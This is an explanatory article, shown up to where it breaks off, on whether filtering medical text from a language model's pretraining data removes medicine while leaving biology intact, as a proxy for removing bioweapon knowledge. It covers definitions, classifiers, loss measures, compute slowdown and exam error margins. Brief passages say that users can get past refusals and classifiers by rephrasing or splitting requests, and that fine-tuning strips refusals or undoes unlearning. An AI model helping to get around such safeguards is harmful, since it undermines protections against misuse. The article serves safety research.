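# Can filtering training data remove medicine from a language model and leave biology?

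## The question and the background it needs

Pretraining data filtering means removing text on a chosen subject from the data a language model learns from, hoping that the model will know little about that subject but as much as it otherwise would about everything else. Developers mainly want to use it on dangerous subjects, especially the making of biological and chemical weapons. But some of the most detailed research uses medicine as a harmless stand-in. Researchers filter out medical text and then check how much biology the model still learns.

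A developer might want a model that can help a biologist design an experiment but can't help anyone build a bioweapon. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call the general aim "capability shaping", which means reducing unwanted abilities without harming the useful ones. This is difficult because both kinds of ability often rest on the same facts. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which helps one researcher create a vaccine and could help somebody else design a deadly pathogen.

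This is already a practical worry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Honest virologists would welcome that help. In 2025, several large developers put extra safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

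### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Developers feed it an enormous body of text and train it to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Weights are also called parameters, so a "one-billion-parameter model" has about a billion of them. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages turn the model into a usable assistant, but Rathi and Radford think they mostly draw out abilities it already gained in pretraining.

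A language model learns medicine because medical knowledge helps it predict text. For example, a model predicting the last word of "Doctors prescribe warfarin to stop the blood from clotting" will do better if its weights hold something like the fact that warfarin prevents clots. Over millions of such sentences, the model learns a good deal of pharmacology. Filtering removes these sentences so that nothing in training pushes the weights towards such facts. But biology textbooks discuss clotting too, so a filter that removes every passage on blood will also remove parts of those textbooks.

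Researchers track all this with the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, so a higher loss is worse. For each token, they take the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, compute −ln p, and average over the whole text. The unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats; at one in ten, the loss would be 2.30. Rathi and Radford use the loss on text that the model never saw in training as a rough measure of how much it knows about a field, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) follows them. Removing medicine and leaving biology should therefore raise the loss on medical articles without changing the loss on biology articles.

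The forget domain is the field that researchers want to keep out of the model. The name is slightly odd, since a filtered model never learned the material. The retain domain is everything the model should still learn, and the closest retained domain is the part of it that overlaps most with the forget domain. In the medical experiments, the closest retained domain is biology.

A loss or a test score means little without a baseline, because small models fail most medical exams whether or not their data was filtered. An experiment therefore needs an unfiltered model of the same size, trained in the same way on the full data. Both models should train on the same amount of text, because filtering removes text and a model trained on less tends to be worse at everything. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, drew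 its filtered data from a larger starting pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models each got the same number of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained its filtered models on a little of the data twice, so that they, like the baseline, trained on 550 billion tokens.

### Why medicine

Both of those teams worked on text close to the real weapons hazard, and their experience shows why others look for a substitute. Filtering can't remove knowledge that the model wouldn't have learned from the unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues tested a medium-sized model on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that borders on weapons work. Their unfiltered baseline got 33.7% right, and blind guessing gets 25%, so a filter could lower the score by less than nine points before it reached chance.

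O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, until the baseline scored 50% on the biology part of WMDP. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they had to build stricter versions before they could trust the results.

Rathi and Radford say they studied medicine because they didn't have the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on actual dangerous capabilities. Their models run from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest learn just enough medicine to measure. When they trained on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages, even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its more educational pages. The smaller models were still too weak for exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect, so the loss is the main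 evidence at those sizes.

Medicine also has ready-made tests and plenty of text. MedMCQA collects questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE has clinical questions from the American licensing exam. PubMed, a large database of medical literature, supplies the text. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to make the WMDP questions and accompanying documents.

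Bengio and colleagues point out that studying how AI helps with weapons development, or merely publishing the results, could inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often use benign proxy tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the pretraining text they had filtered, but cardiology articles would not need that precaution.

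The best reason to use medicine to study a filter's side effects is that biology is so close to it. Biology shares cells, genes, proteins and viruses with medicine, along with much of its vocabulary, which makes it a good place to look for damage. Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, chose medicine partly for this reason. If researchers removed medicine and then checked the model only on philosophy, a very crude filter could pass. Rathi and Radford call their biology articles a "canary" because the harm from a filter that cuts too widely should show up there early. Chen and colleagues reasoned similarly about weapons text, and singled out ordinary chemistry and biology as the useful knowledge most exposed to an over-aggressive filter.

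### Where a developer can step in

Filtering happens before the model has learned anything. The alternatives are to change the model afterwards, by unlearning, or to control how it responds to users. Most of the protection users encounter is of this last kind. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. These measures leave the knowledge in the model, as Anthropic says of its own safeguards, so a persistent user can sometimes get the answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

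The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A classifier on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy running on someone else's machine. Anyone with a copy can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on text they choose.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. The usual method of comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disrupts the model's internal handling of the forget domain. Unlearning has two advantages over filtering: it works on an existing model, and it can target whatever the model has learned, whereas a filter can only go by what the text looks like. But several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo the existing techniques, according to the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues review. They quote Jain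 and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as learning a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, so more training on the right text can bring those abilities back. Unlearning can also harm knowledge that the developer meant to keep, which in this case would be biology.

Filtering the training data attracts interest because it should leave no hidden knowledge of the removed subject in the model. Developers run a classifier over the training text, drop either whole documents (document filtering) or only the offending words and phrases (token filtering), and pretrain on the rest. An attacker who wants the missing subject then has to teach it to the model, which takes both text and computing time. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good text on real weapons would be harder to get than the computing time. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, since nobody can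 recall a model once people have downloaded it. Filtering also takes little computation; O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the amount that went into training.

Filtering training data can be an expensive decision even when the filter itself is cheap to run. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who also wants a version that can discuss advanced virology, perhaps for a vetted biosecurity lab, has to train a second model, which Anthropic considers cost prohibitive at the size of the leading models. Rathi and Radford think a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently. Either way, the developer has to choose what to cut before seeing how the cuts affect the finished model. The classifier makes mistakes, the text comes in many languages, and, as Bengio and colleagues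 note, whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. If the filter removes some immunology along with the material on pathogens, the developer finds out after paying for the training run.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, the sort of fact that appears in a small share of documents, much better than general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Medicine and weapons science are both knowledge of this sort, which is one reason to compare them.

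### One question that is really three

Whether filtering can remove medicine and leave biology depends on the answers to three separate questions, and an experiment can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does the medicine go? Classifiers miss things, and medical remarks turn up in news stories, novels and advice on gardening. Rathi and Radford raise the worry that a model which learns efficiently might need only a few stray examples. There is also the matter of what "go" means, since a model might fail a licensing exam and still give a passable answer about a sore throat.

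2. Does the biology stay? Some damage is hard to avoid when the two fields share so much text, so the useful thing to know is how much biology a developer gives up for a given amount of medicine. That depends in part on a decision made by people before any training starts, about which side of the line a subject like virology or immunology belongs on. It may also depend on something that no choice of line can fix. Anthropic regards it as an open problem that some dual-use abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

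3. Does the result carry over to real hazards? Glarou and Jaggi say plainly that their experiments, on models of up to about a billion parameters, don't establish this. Medicine is a huge everyday subject that people write about everywhere. Weapons knowledge is narrow and technical, and it may well sit closer to its harmless neighbours than medicine does to biology.

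## Where the line between medicine and biology is drawn

Removing medicine from training data requires a definition of medicine. Rathi and Radford based theirs mostly on the topics in their medical tests, focusing on information that could be useful in a clinic. The tests were MedMCQA, MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

### What counts as medicine

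Their definition consists of two lists. Text on these subjects counts as medical:

- symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and other clinical information
- medical procedures and devices
- the pharmaceutical and medical industries
- human physiology
- disease, pathology, immunology and virology
- neurology and neurological disorders
- medical genetics

Text on these subjects does not:

- biochemistry or genetics without a medical side
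- epidemiology and public health
- psychiatry, psychology and mental illness
- childcare and pregnancy
- healthcare policy or education
- cosmetic surgery
- meditation and wellness
- animal cognition and behaviour
- everyday mentions of body parts, as in "a good head for figures"

The first list includes much of what a biology degree teaches, such as how the kidney filters blood, how antibodies recognise a virus and how nerve cells fire. Ecology, evolution, botany, zoology and much of cell and molecular biology still count as biology. If a filtered model can't explain how kidneys make urine, this definition counts that as successful filtering and not as harm to biology. The scoring draws the line in the same place, since Rathi and Radford count six MMLU subjects as medicine, including anatomy and virology.

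The definition partly determines the result before training starts. It counts the parts of biology most closely tied to medicine, such as human physiology and pathology, as medicine, which probably makes the two fields look easier to separate than they are. This choice is reasonable, because a filter that left those parts in would leave the model knowing a great deal of medicine. But when an experiment finds that biology survived, "biology" covers less than most readers would assume.

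The second list causes the opposite problem, because it leaves medical text in the training data. From that text, a model could learn which drugs treat depression, how to manage high blood pressure in pregnancy and how cholera spreads through a city, yet researchers would still describe it as a model without medicine. The American medical licensing exam has questions on psychiatry, pregnancy and epidemiology, so even a perfect filter would leave the model with some of the knowledge the exam tests.

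Glarou and Jaggi reused both lists with small changes. They added anatomy to physiology and narrowed "disease" to "disease in humans". The bigger change is in how they apply the lists. Their annotator, the open-weight language model Qwen3-30B, sorts each document into one of five classes: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other. Only the first class counts as medicine. An annotator with just a yes-or-no choice might well label a page about kidney disease in cats as medicine, since it reads so much like medicine. With five classes, the annotator can label the page veterinary. They also told the annotator to judge a document by its subject and not by its vocabulary.

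The two researchers then checked the annotator against 300 documents they had labelled by hand, and it got an F1 of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of documents marked as medical that really were medical, with recall, the share of truly medical documents that the annotator found. The annotator and the researchers therefore sometimes disagreed about what counts as medicine, even though the prompt included a definition.

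The two teams seem to have classed quite different shares of FineWeb-Edu as medicine. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical. Glarou and Jaggi don't give a matching figure, but their filter's error rates allow an estimate. When they removed the most medical-looking documents, up to 20% of the corpus, they caught 99% of the medical documents, and 45% of what they removed was medical. Medicine is therefore about 0.20 × 0.45 / 0.99, or 9% of the corpus. A stricter cut at 5%, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51, also gives 9%. This estimate is rough because it mixes shares of documents with shares of tokens. Still, the two teams differ by about a factor of two despite using nearly the same lists. The five classes, the different annotators and the different thresholds may each explain some of the gap.

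A third group, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), drew the line in *Where Does the Signal Live?* to collect medical text rather than remove it. They wanted to train French medical models for the health technology company Doctolib. They sorted health pages into 15 classes. One is "Biomedical & mechanistic science", which covers laboratory research, biological pathways, and experiments on cells and animals. Another is public health, including epidemiology. Huang and colleagues count both as medicine, but Rathi and Radford would keep nearly all of the public health pages and probably much of the laboratory science. Public health is the largest class in Huang and colleagues' main web collection, at 22% of the health pages, so whether it counts as medicine affects a lot of text.

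Measured against the labels of a larger language model, their classifier got an F1 of 0.85 on public health but only 0.70 on biomedical science, the class that borders on biology. It did even worse on clinical cases, which are clearly medical, with 0.63. Biomedical science and clinical cases are both rare in the test data, and that may affect their scores more than closeness to biology does.

### How much medicine is in other text

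Medical and biological text mostly don't sit in separate documents, which makes any definition harder to apply. Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over the corpus and found that only around 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. In the remaining 40% or so, medical tokens were present but made up no more than a tenth of the text.

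One article in the data used to build the classifier describes a hydroponic farm and mentions in passing that sterile growing conditions keep out *E. coli* and salmonella. The article isn't about medicine, but a model trained on it learns something about foodborne illness.

The 23% is probably too low. The token classifier makes mistakes, and a single false positive in a long document removes it from the group with no medicine. FineWeb-Edu is also a selection of educational pages, and an ordinary sample of the web would probably contain less medicine. The 37% is more reliable, since a few errors wouldn't push a document over the one-tenth threshold.

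Documents classified as medical also contain non-medical text. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical according to the token labels. Rathi and Radford conclude that document filtering removes the other half by mistake. That may overstate the damage, because much of that half must be ordinary connecting prose, which a model can learn from other documents. The figures don't show how much of it explains cells and genes, which is the part that matters for biology.

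Document filtering also leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. If 37% of documents are more than a tenth medical and the filter removes 18% of all documents, then at least 19% are more than a tenth medical and remain. A developer can lower the threshold to catch them, but that means discarding documents that are mostly about something else.

The most medical documents are less mixed. In a sample resembling the top 5% of their corpus, Glarou and Jaggi found that 71% of tokens carried a medical label. Huang and colleagues looked at French web pages that a classifier had sorted under health. Medical terms made up less than 5% of the characters in 47% of these pages, and 30% or more in only about 2%. Some of the difference arises because Huang and colleagues counted only the terms themselves, whereas Rathi and Radford wanted to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather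 than just "catheter".

### Three passages near the line

The examples below show how these definitions apply to particular pieces of text. The labels come from reading the lists by hand, and a trained classifier might label the same text differently.

Rathi and Radford list human physiology as content to remove and non-medical biochemistry as content to keep. A short account of how insulin works could fit either category. It might explain that insulin binds to a receptor on a muscle cell, setting off a chain of reactions that moves glucose transporters to the cell's surface so that sugar can enter. This passage mentions no patient or treatment, so their focus on clinical usefulness favours keeping it. Adding a sentence that says the response is weak in type 2 diabetes would tip it towards medicine.

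Glarou and Jaggi would keep or remove the passage depending on the rest of the document. They would keep it in a chapter on how cells respond to signals, which counts as molecular biology, but remove it along with the rest of an article on diabetes. Huang and colleagues would treat it as medical, because their biomedical class includes pathways and their list of medical terms includes proteins and receptors. However, they only look at pages that an earlier classifier has sorted under health. That classifier also has a science category, so it might sort a page from a biochemistry textbook there, and they would never see it.

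The second passage describes how an influenza virus enters a host cell in the airway. The virus attaches to sugars on the cell's surface, the cell takes it in, and the virus releases its genes. Rathi and Radford would remove this passage because it is virology, and so would Glarou and Jaggi. Huang and colleagues would also count it as medical.

The line is harder to draw for viruses that don't infect humans. Some infect only bacteria, and biologists learned much of early molecular genetics from them. Rathi and Radford's list includes "virology" without qualification, so a literal reading would remove text about these viruses, although few doctors would need it. Glarou and Jaggi's wording is "virology, immunology or disease in humans", and it isn't clear whether "in humans" applies to virology. Their annotator could reasonably label text about a bacterial virus as molecular biology and text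 about a cattle virus as veterinary. Huang and colleagues' list of medical terms includes bacteria and viruses of every kind. If a filter's definition of medicine alone damages a model's knowledge of biology, the damage is likely to include knowledge of viruses that don't infect humans.

Rathi and Radford point out that the word "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security, and only the surrounding text shows which. Filtering by a list of forbidden words therefore can't separate the two meanings.

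The third passage is a real example that Rathi and Radford print of text their classifier had to label. It says that farmers may one day grow edible vaccines in genetically modified crops, mentions sweet potatoes and the Norwalk and hepatitis B viruses, and ends with the hope that cheaper vaccines will reach poor people in developing countries. Under their lists, vaccines against a human virus are immunology, which is medical. Modifying a sweet potato is non-medical genetics, and getting vaccines to the poor is public health, which is also non-medical.

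A token filter can in principle divide the paragraph, hiding the words about hepatitis and keeping those about the potato. A document filter must keep or remove the whole article. Glarou and Jaggi's annotator classifies by subject, so if the article is about modified crops, it would probably be assigned to a biology class and kept, including the sentences on vaccines. If the article is about vaccines, the plant genetics is removed too. Huang and colleagues could place the article under public health or biomedical science, both of which are in their medical set.

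### Text about medicine and text that teaches medicine

So far the line has been drawn by subject, but a developer who filters data cares about what the model will be able to do afterwards. A drug company's quarterly results count as medical because they are about the pharmaceutical industry, but they teach hardly anything about treating a patient. A chemistry chapter on acids and buffers isn't about medicine, yet it helps a reader understand what goes wrong when a patient's blood is too acidic.

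Researchers call text of the useful kind influential, and they have a fairly exact meaning for it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write the effect of removing a document z as

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Here f could be the model's score on a medical exam, θ the weights after training on everything, and θ₋z the weights after training on everything except document z. If the score drops without the document, the model learned some medicine from it, whatever the document's subject. Training is partly random, so the comparison has to allow for that. The effects of removing single documents also can't simply be added up to give the effect of removing many. Removing one page on insulin may change nothing because a thousand other pages contain the same information, while removing all of them would change a lot.

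Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, which they use as a proxy for tokens that improve medical ability. They acknowledge that they don't measure that effect directly, and that the classifier will remove some tokens that don't matter and miss some that do. They defend the proxy by pointing out that the filtered models became much worse at medicine, so it seems to work well enough at the model sizes they trained.

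There is direct evidence that the two kinds of text differ. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for the passages behind an eight-billion-parameter model's answers about 5,415 simple facts, such as which country a college is in. They used several methods, including BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and their own TrackStar. TrackStar estimates influence from gradients, the adjustments that each passage would make to the model's weights.

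BM25 was better at finding passages that actually stated the fact. When the model was trained for one extra step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more. Many of the influential passages did state the fact, but others only strengthened the model's general expectations about names, common entities and kinds of relation. Such a passage might make "USA" a more likely answer for anything that sounds like an American college.

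For medicine, this suggests that a model could get some answers right from text that no medical classifier would flag. The evidence is limited because these were trivia questions, and one extra training step at the end isn't the same as leaving a passage out of training from the start. Chang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as models got larger and trained on more text. If that continues, choosing text by its subject should work better for big models than for small ones.

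Huang and colleagues found another sign that a page's subject doesn't fully capture how useful it is for training. They trained models on differently filtered health pages and tested them on seven French medical tasks. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, training on the unfiltered pages gave a score of 45. Keeping only the five most biomedical and clinical classes raised it to 64, while keeping pages in which medical terms made up at least a tenth of the characters raised it to 78. The margins of error are up to 15 points, and several of the tasks involve spotting medical terms in text, which favours pages full of them.

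An alternative is to filter by influence itself. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried this to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Some documents had scored highly because of common function words, and others because of a few odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then used influence to select about 2% of tokens and penalised the model on those during pretraining, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

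That difference is impressive, but it may not carry over from toxicity to factual knowledge like medicine. Matlin and colleagues consider it an open question whether influence can beat a low-compute token classifier like Rathi and Radford's once the compute needed to estimate influence is included.

Filtering by influence may also not preserve more biology than filtering by subject. A filter that goes by subject can keep the passage on insulin as biochemistry, but the passage also brings a model partway to understanding diabetes, so a filter that removes whatever improves medical ability might cut it. To protect biology, the filter would have to weigh what a passage teaches about medicine against what it teaches about everything else. Glarou and Jaggi mention scoring documents in this relative way as a possible refinement, though they regard even that as only an estimate of what the model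 will learn.

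## How damage to biology is measured

Researchers measure a filter's damage to biology by comparing the filtered model with the unfiltered baseline. They can compare the loss on articles, scores on exam questions, the loss on the correct answers to those questions, or grades for written answers. These measures can give very different results. The performance of the smallest model that Glarou and Jaggi filtered fell more in biology than in medicine by one measure, but only about a third as much by another.

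### Loss on held-out text

Rathi and Radford used three sets of held-out text, meaning text kept out of the training data. The medical set came from PubMed articles, and the biology set came from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. The general set came from arXiv, a similar site mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, and from PhilPapers, which covers philosophy.

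PubMed contains some non-medical papers, and bioRxiv contains many medical ones. Rathi and Radford therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the other two. They then removed unrelated tokens from the remaining documents, using the labelling method they had used to build their filter. In the biology articles, the unrelated tokens are the medical ones.

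Removing medical words from the test leaves the overlap between biology and medicine unscored, and that is where damage is most likely. For example, an article about a yeast protein might mention that people with a faulty version of the gene get cancer. If the words about cancer are removed, the model's loss on them can't count as damage to biology. They are removed for a good reason, since otherwise the filter's intended effect on medicine would be counted as harm to biology. But the biology result may then look better than a biologist reading whole papers would find it. The labelling method may also make systematic mistakes, which the filter and the test would then share.

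Glarou and Jaggi kept the overlap visible. They used bioRxiv abstracts and sorted them by the subject that each paper's authors had chosen. They grouped eight subjects as medical-adjacent:

- neuroscience
- immunology
- microbiology
- cancer biology
- physiology
- pharmacology and toxicology
- pathology
- epidemiology

Their biology set consists of the other eighteen subjects. They also report the loss on the medical-adjacent abstracts, which shows whether the damage is worse on topics closer to medicine.

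The division is crude because a paper's subject is a poor guide to how medical it is. Microbiology is in the medical-adjacent group, but it includes viruses that infect only bacteria. If a filter removes text about those viruses, the damage shows up in that group and not in the main biology score. An abstract on an inherited disease could also be classified as genetics and count as biology.

An average over a long text can also hide a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a biology test concern viruses that infect bacteria, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by 1 nat without changing the loss on the others. The model now gives the right token about 37% of the probability it used to when the text concerns these viruses, but the average loss rises by only 0.05 nats.

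The opposite can also happen, when a few terrible predictions push up the average. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues checked for this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where they tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They plotted the loss of every token in their biology test and found that the whole distribution had shifted upwards, so a few extreme values could not explain the rise. A model can also give certain words an extremely low probability even when it knows the subject. To correct for this, they trained a small adjustment to the model's output scores before measuring the loss.

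That problem matters for token filtering, in which the model isn't trained to predict medical words, so its loss on those words will almost certainly rise. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the loss is somewhat "privileged" for this reason, and they also tested their largest models on exams.

When researchers remove medicine but keep the amount of training the same, the model trains on more of everything else. Shilov and colleagues found that filtered models did slightly better than the baseline on general subjects, which they attributed to the extra text. In a medical experiment, some of the extra text will be about biology, so the measured damage to biology is the loss from filtering minus any gain from that text. A developer with no spare text to replace what was removed could see more damage to biology.

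### From loss to compute slowdown

Losses are hard to interpret on their own because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, a model needs far less data and compute to go from a loss of 10 to 9 than from 3 to 2. They therefore convert the loss into compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, as do Rathi and Radford. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute the unfiltered baseline would need to reach the same loss.

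The conversion relies on a regularity in how models improve. Over a wide range, the baseline's loss L falls with compute C roughly as a power law:

L = aC^(−α)

Here a and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of baseline models of different sizes. Now take a filtered model trained with compute C whose loss is r times the baseline's, or r·aC^(−α). The baseline would have reached this worse loss with some smaller amount of compute, C′:

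a(C′)^(−α) = r·aC^(−α)

Cancelling a and solving for C′ gives C′ = C·r^(−1/α), so the slowdown is

C / C′ = r^(1/α)

Because α is small, the exponent 1/α is large. If α were 0.05, for example, the exponent would be 20. A 10% increase in the filtered model's loss would then give a slowdown of 1.1^20, or about 7×, and a 56% increase would give 1.56^20, or about 7,000×. With this α, Rathi and Radford's figure of over 7,000× for medicine would mean that the loss had risen by a bit more than half, although a slowdown that large sounds as though hardly any medical knowledge could be left.

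The slowdown also depends heavily on α. With α = 0.1, a 56% rise gives a slowdown of about 85× instead of 7,000×. Slowdowns from experiments that used different text are therefore hard to compare.

The same conversion applies to biology, where it makes small rises in loss look more serious. With α = 0.05, a 1% rise in biology loss means a slowdown of 1.22×, so for biology the developer has in effect wasted nearly a fifth of the compute. That is a substantial loss on a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

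Rathi and Radford plot the baseline's loss against compute, both on logarithmic scales, join the points with straight lines and read off the compute that matches the filtered model's loss. They therefore don't need to assume one value of α for the whole range. This works well between the points, which cover models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of the size, and the largest baseline used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000× corresponds to a baseline of around 22 million parameters, so that figure must come from extending the line well below the smallest model.

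Extending the line is risky because the power law above has no floor. No model can predict text perfectly, so the usual formulas include a level that the loss can't go below, as *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does. Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.5 nats, of which 1.5 is the floor, and the remainder falls with an exponent of 0.15. Near the baseline, this curve is almost indistinguishable from a plain power law with α = 0.06. For a 10% rise in loss, the curve with a floor gives a slowdown of 4.4× and the plain power law gives 4.9×. For a 56% rise, they give about 340× and 1,650×. Estimated slowdowns in the thousands are therefore rough, though those of a few times are fairly solid.

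Shilov and colleagues report the same quantity as a percentage, the share of the compute that the baseline would not have needed. A slowdown of 7× becomes a penalty of 86%, and 7,000× becomes 99.99%. Percentages are easier to read when the damage is small, which makes them useful for biology, but large slowdowns all give values close to 100%. The group also fitted a separate curve for each kind of test text, because the loss may fall faster with compute on one subject than on another. A rise of 0.1 nats may therefore correspond to more compute in biology than in medicine.

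The loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as what the model can do. A medical slowdown of 7,000× means the filtered model predicts medical text about as badly as a tiny unfiltered model, not that somebody would need 7,000 times as much compute to teach it medicine. Shilov and colleagues warn against reading too much into their own large penalties for much the same reason.

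### Exam questions

An exam score is easier to understand. Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on the medical exams described earlier and on three groups of MMLU questions: biology, other science and technical subjects, and everything else. They first had to teach the models to take exams by training each one briefly on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, which raised the score on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. Bhagia and colleagues note that models normally can't pick an answer by its letter until they have several billion parameters.

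Rathi and Radford also used cloze scoring, which avoids this training. They computed the loss on the text of each possible answer and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The results were similar.

The trouble with the biology exam is its size. MMLU has two biology subjects, one at high school level and one at college level, and together they hold 454 questions. A score on 454 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the questions that somebody might have asked. If the model gets a share p of N questions right, the 95% margin of error is

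1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.4 and N = 454, the margin is ±4.5 percentage points. The table gives the margin for each exam at p = 0.4, using Glarou and Jaggi's question counts.

| Exam | Questions | 95% margin at 40% correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | 454 | ±4.5 points |
| MMLU medicine | 1,111 | ±2.9 points |
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | ±2.7 points |
| MMLU, other science and technical subjects | 2,564 | ±1.9 points |
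| MedMCQA | 4,183 | ±1.5 points |
| MMLU, remaining subjects | 9,253 | ±1.0 points |

Researchers are looking for a small drop in biology, which takes a longer exam to detect, but the biology exam is the shortest. They expect a large drop in medicine, which even a short exam would reveal.

The margin on the difference between two models' scores can be wider than the ±4.5 points on a single score. If each model answered its own random set of 454 questions, it would be √2 times as large, or ±6.4 points. But both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so some of the noise cancels when researchers compare them question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the error on the difference is about as large as the error on one score, which here means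 ±4.5 points. Small models that often guess probably have less overlap in the questions they miss, so their margin may be closer to ±6.4 points.

If filtering really lowers a model's biology score by three points, an experiment with a margin of error of ±4.5 points would show a statistically significant drop only about one time in four. The other three times, the researchers could truthfully report no significant damage. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,300 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes a formula for calculating the number of questions needed before running a test, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

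These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training again with the text in a different random order would give a slightly different model. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each of their models once, so this variation can't be measured from their results.

Another problem with the exam is that school biology includes the human body, so a filtered model can lose biology marks for not knowing what its makers meant to remove. Rathi and Radford's cleaned articles have the opposite fault. Researchers could fix the exam by sorting its 454 questions by hand, but that would make it even shorter.

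### Task loss

Exam scores have another weakness for small models, which often score close to chance and so have almost no room to get worse.

Task loss, which is the loss on the text of the correct answer given the question, avoids this. Glarou and Jaggi show the model the question followed by "Answer:", without any options, and measure how much probability it gives to the right answer. They average the loss over the tokens of the answer, then over the questions in each exam. They give every medical exam equal weight so that MedQuAD, a set of 16,407 medical questions with written answers, doesn't dominate the average. To reduce random variation, they repeat this at four points in the last tenth of training and subtract the baseline's task loss at the same point each time.

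Suppose the right answer to an exam question is a single token. Before filtering, a model gives it a probability of 10% and gives the most likely wrong answer 30%. After filtering, the right answer's probability falls to 2%. The model picks the wrong answer in both cases, so its exam score doesn't change, but its task loss on the question rises by ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

Bhagia and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as task loss falls. Accuracy stays near chance while task loss is high, then climbs steeply and levels off near the top. Small models are often on the first flat part of the curve, where task loss can change a good deal without changing accuracy.

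Task loss can also exaggerate damage, because it doesn't account for the wrong answers. If the right answer falls from 10% to 2% while the best wrong answer falls from 5% to 1%, the task loss again rises by 1.61 nats, but the right answer is still the more likely one. That could happen if a filter lowered the probability the model gives to scientific wording in general without making it less accurate on the facts. Leaving out the answer options adds to the problem, because many exam questions start with "Which of the following", and without the list they may have dozens of good answers besides the official one.

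*DataDecide* (2025) tested whether small models can show which training data will be best for a larger one. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer predicted this at least as well as any other measure. At sizes closer to the larger model's, accuracy and measures that penalise probability on wrong answers tended to predict it better. This suggests that task loss is a sensible choice for the models in the medical experiments, but that a developer filtering a much bigger model would do better to use exam scores as well.

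### The selectivity ratio

The selectivity ratio is the rise in loss on biology divided by the rise in loss on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi report it as "retain/target". A lower ratio means less damage to biology for the same effect on medicine.

For example, suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.60 on PubMed and 2.80 on bioRxiv, and after filtering the losses are 3.10 and 2.90. The loss rises by 0.50 nats on medicine and 0.10 on biology, so the ratio of the biology rise to the medicine rise is 0.2. If both losses had risen by 0.50, the ratio would be 1, and the filter would have hurt biology as much as medicine.

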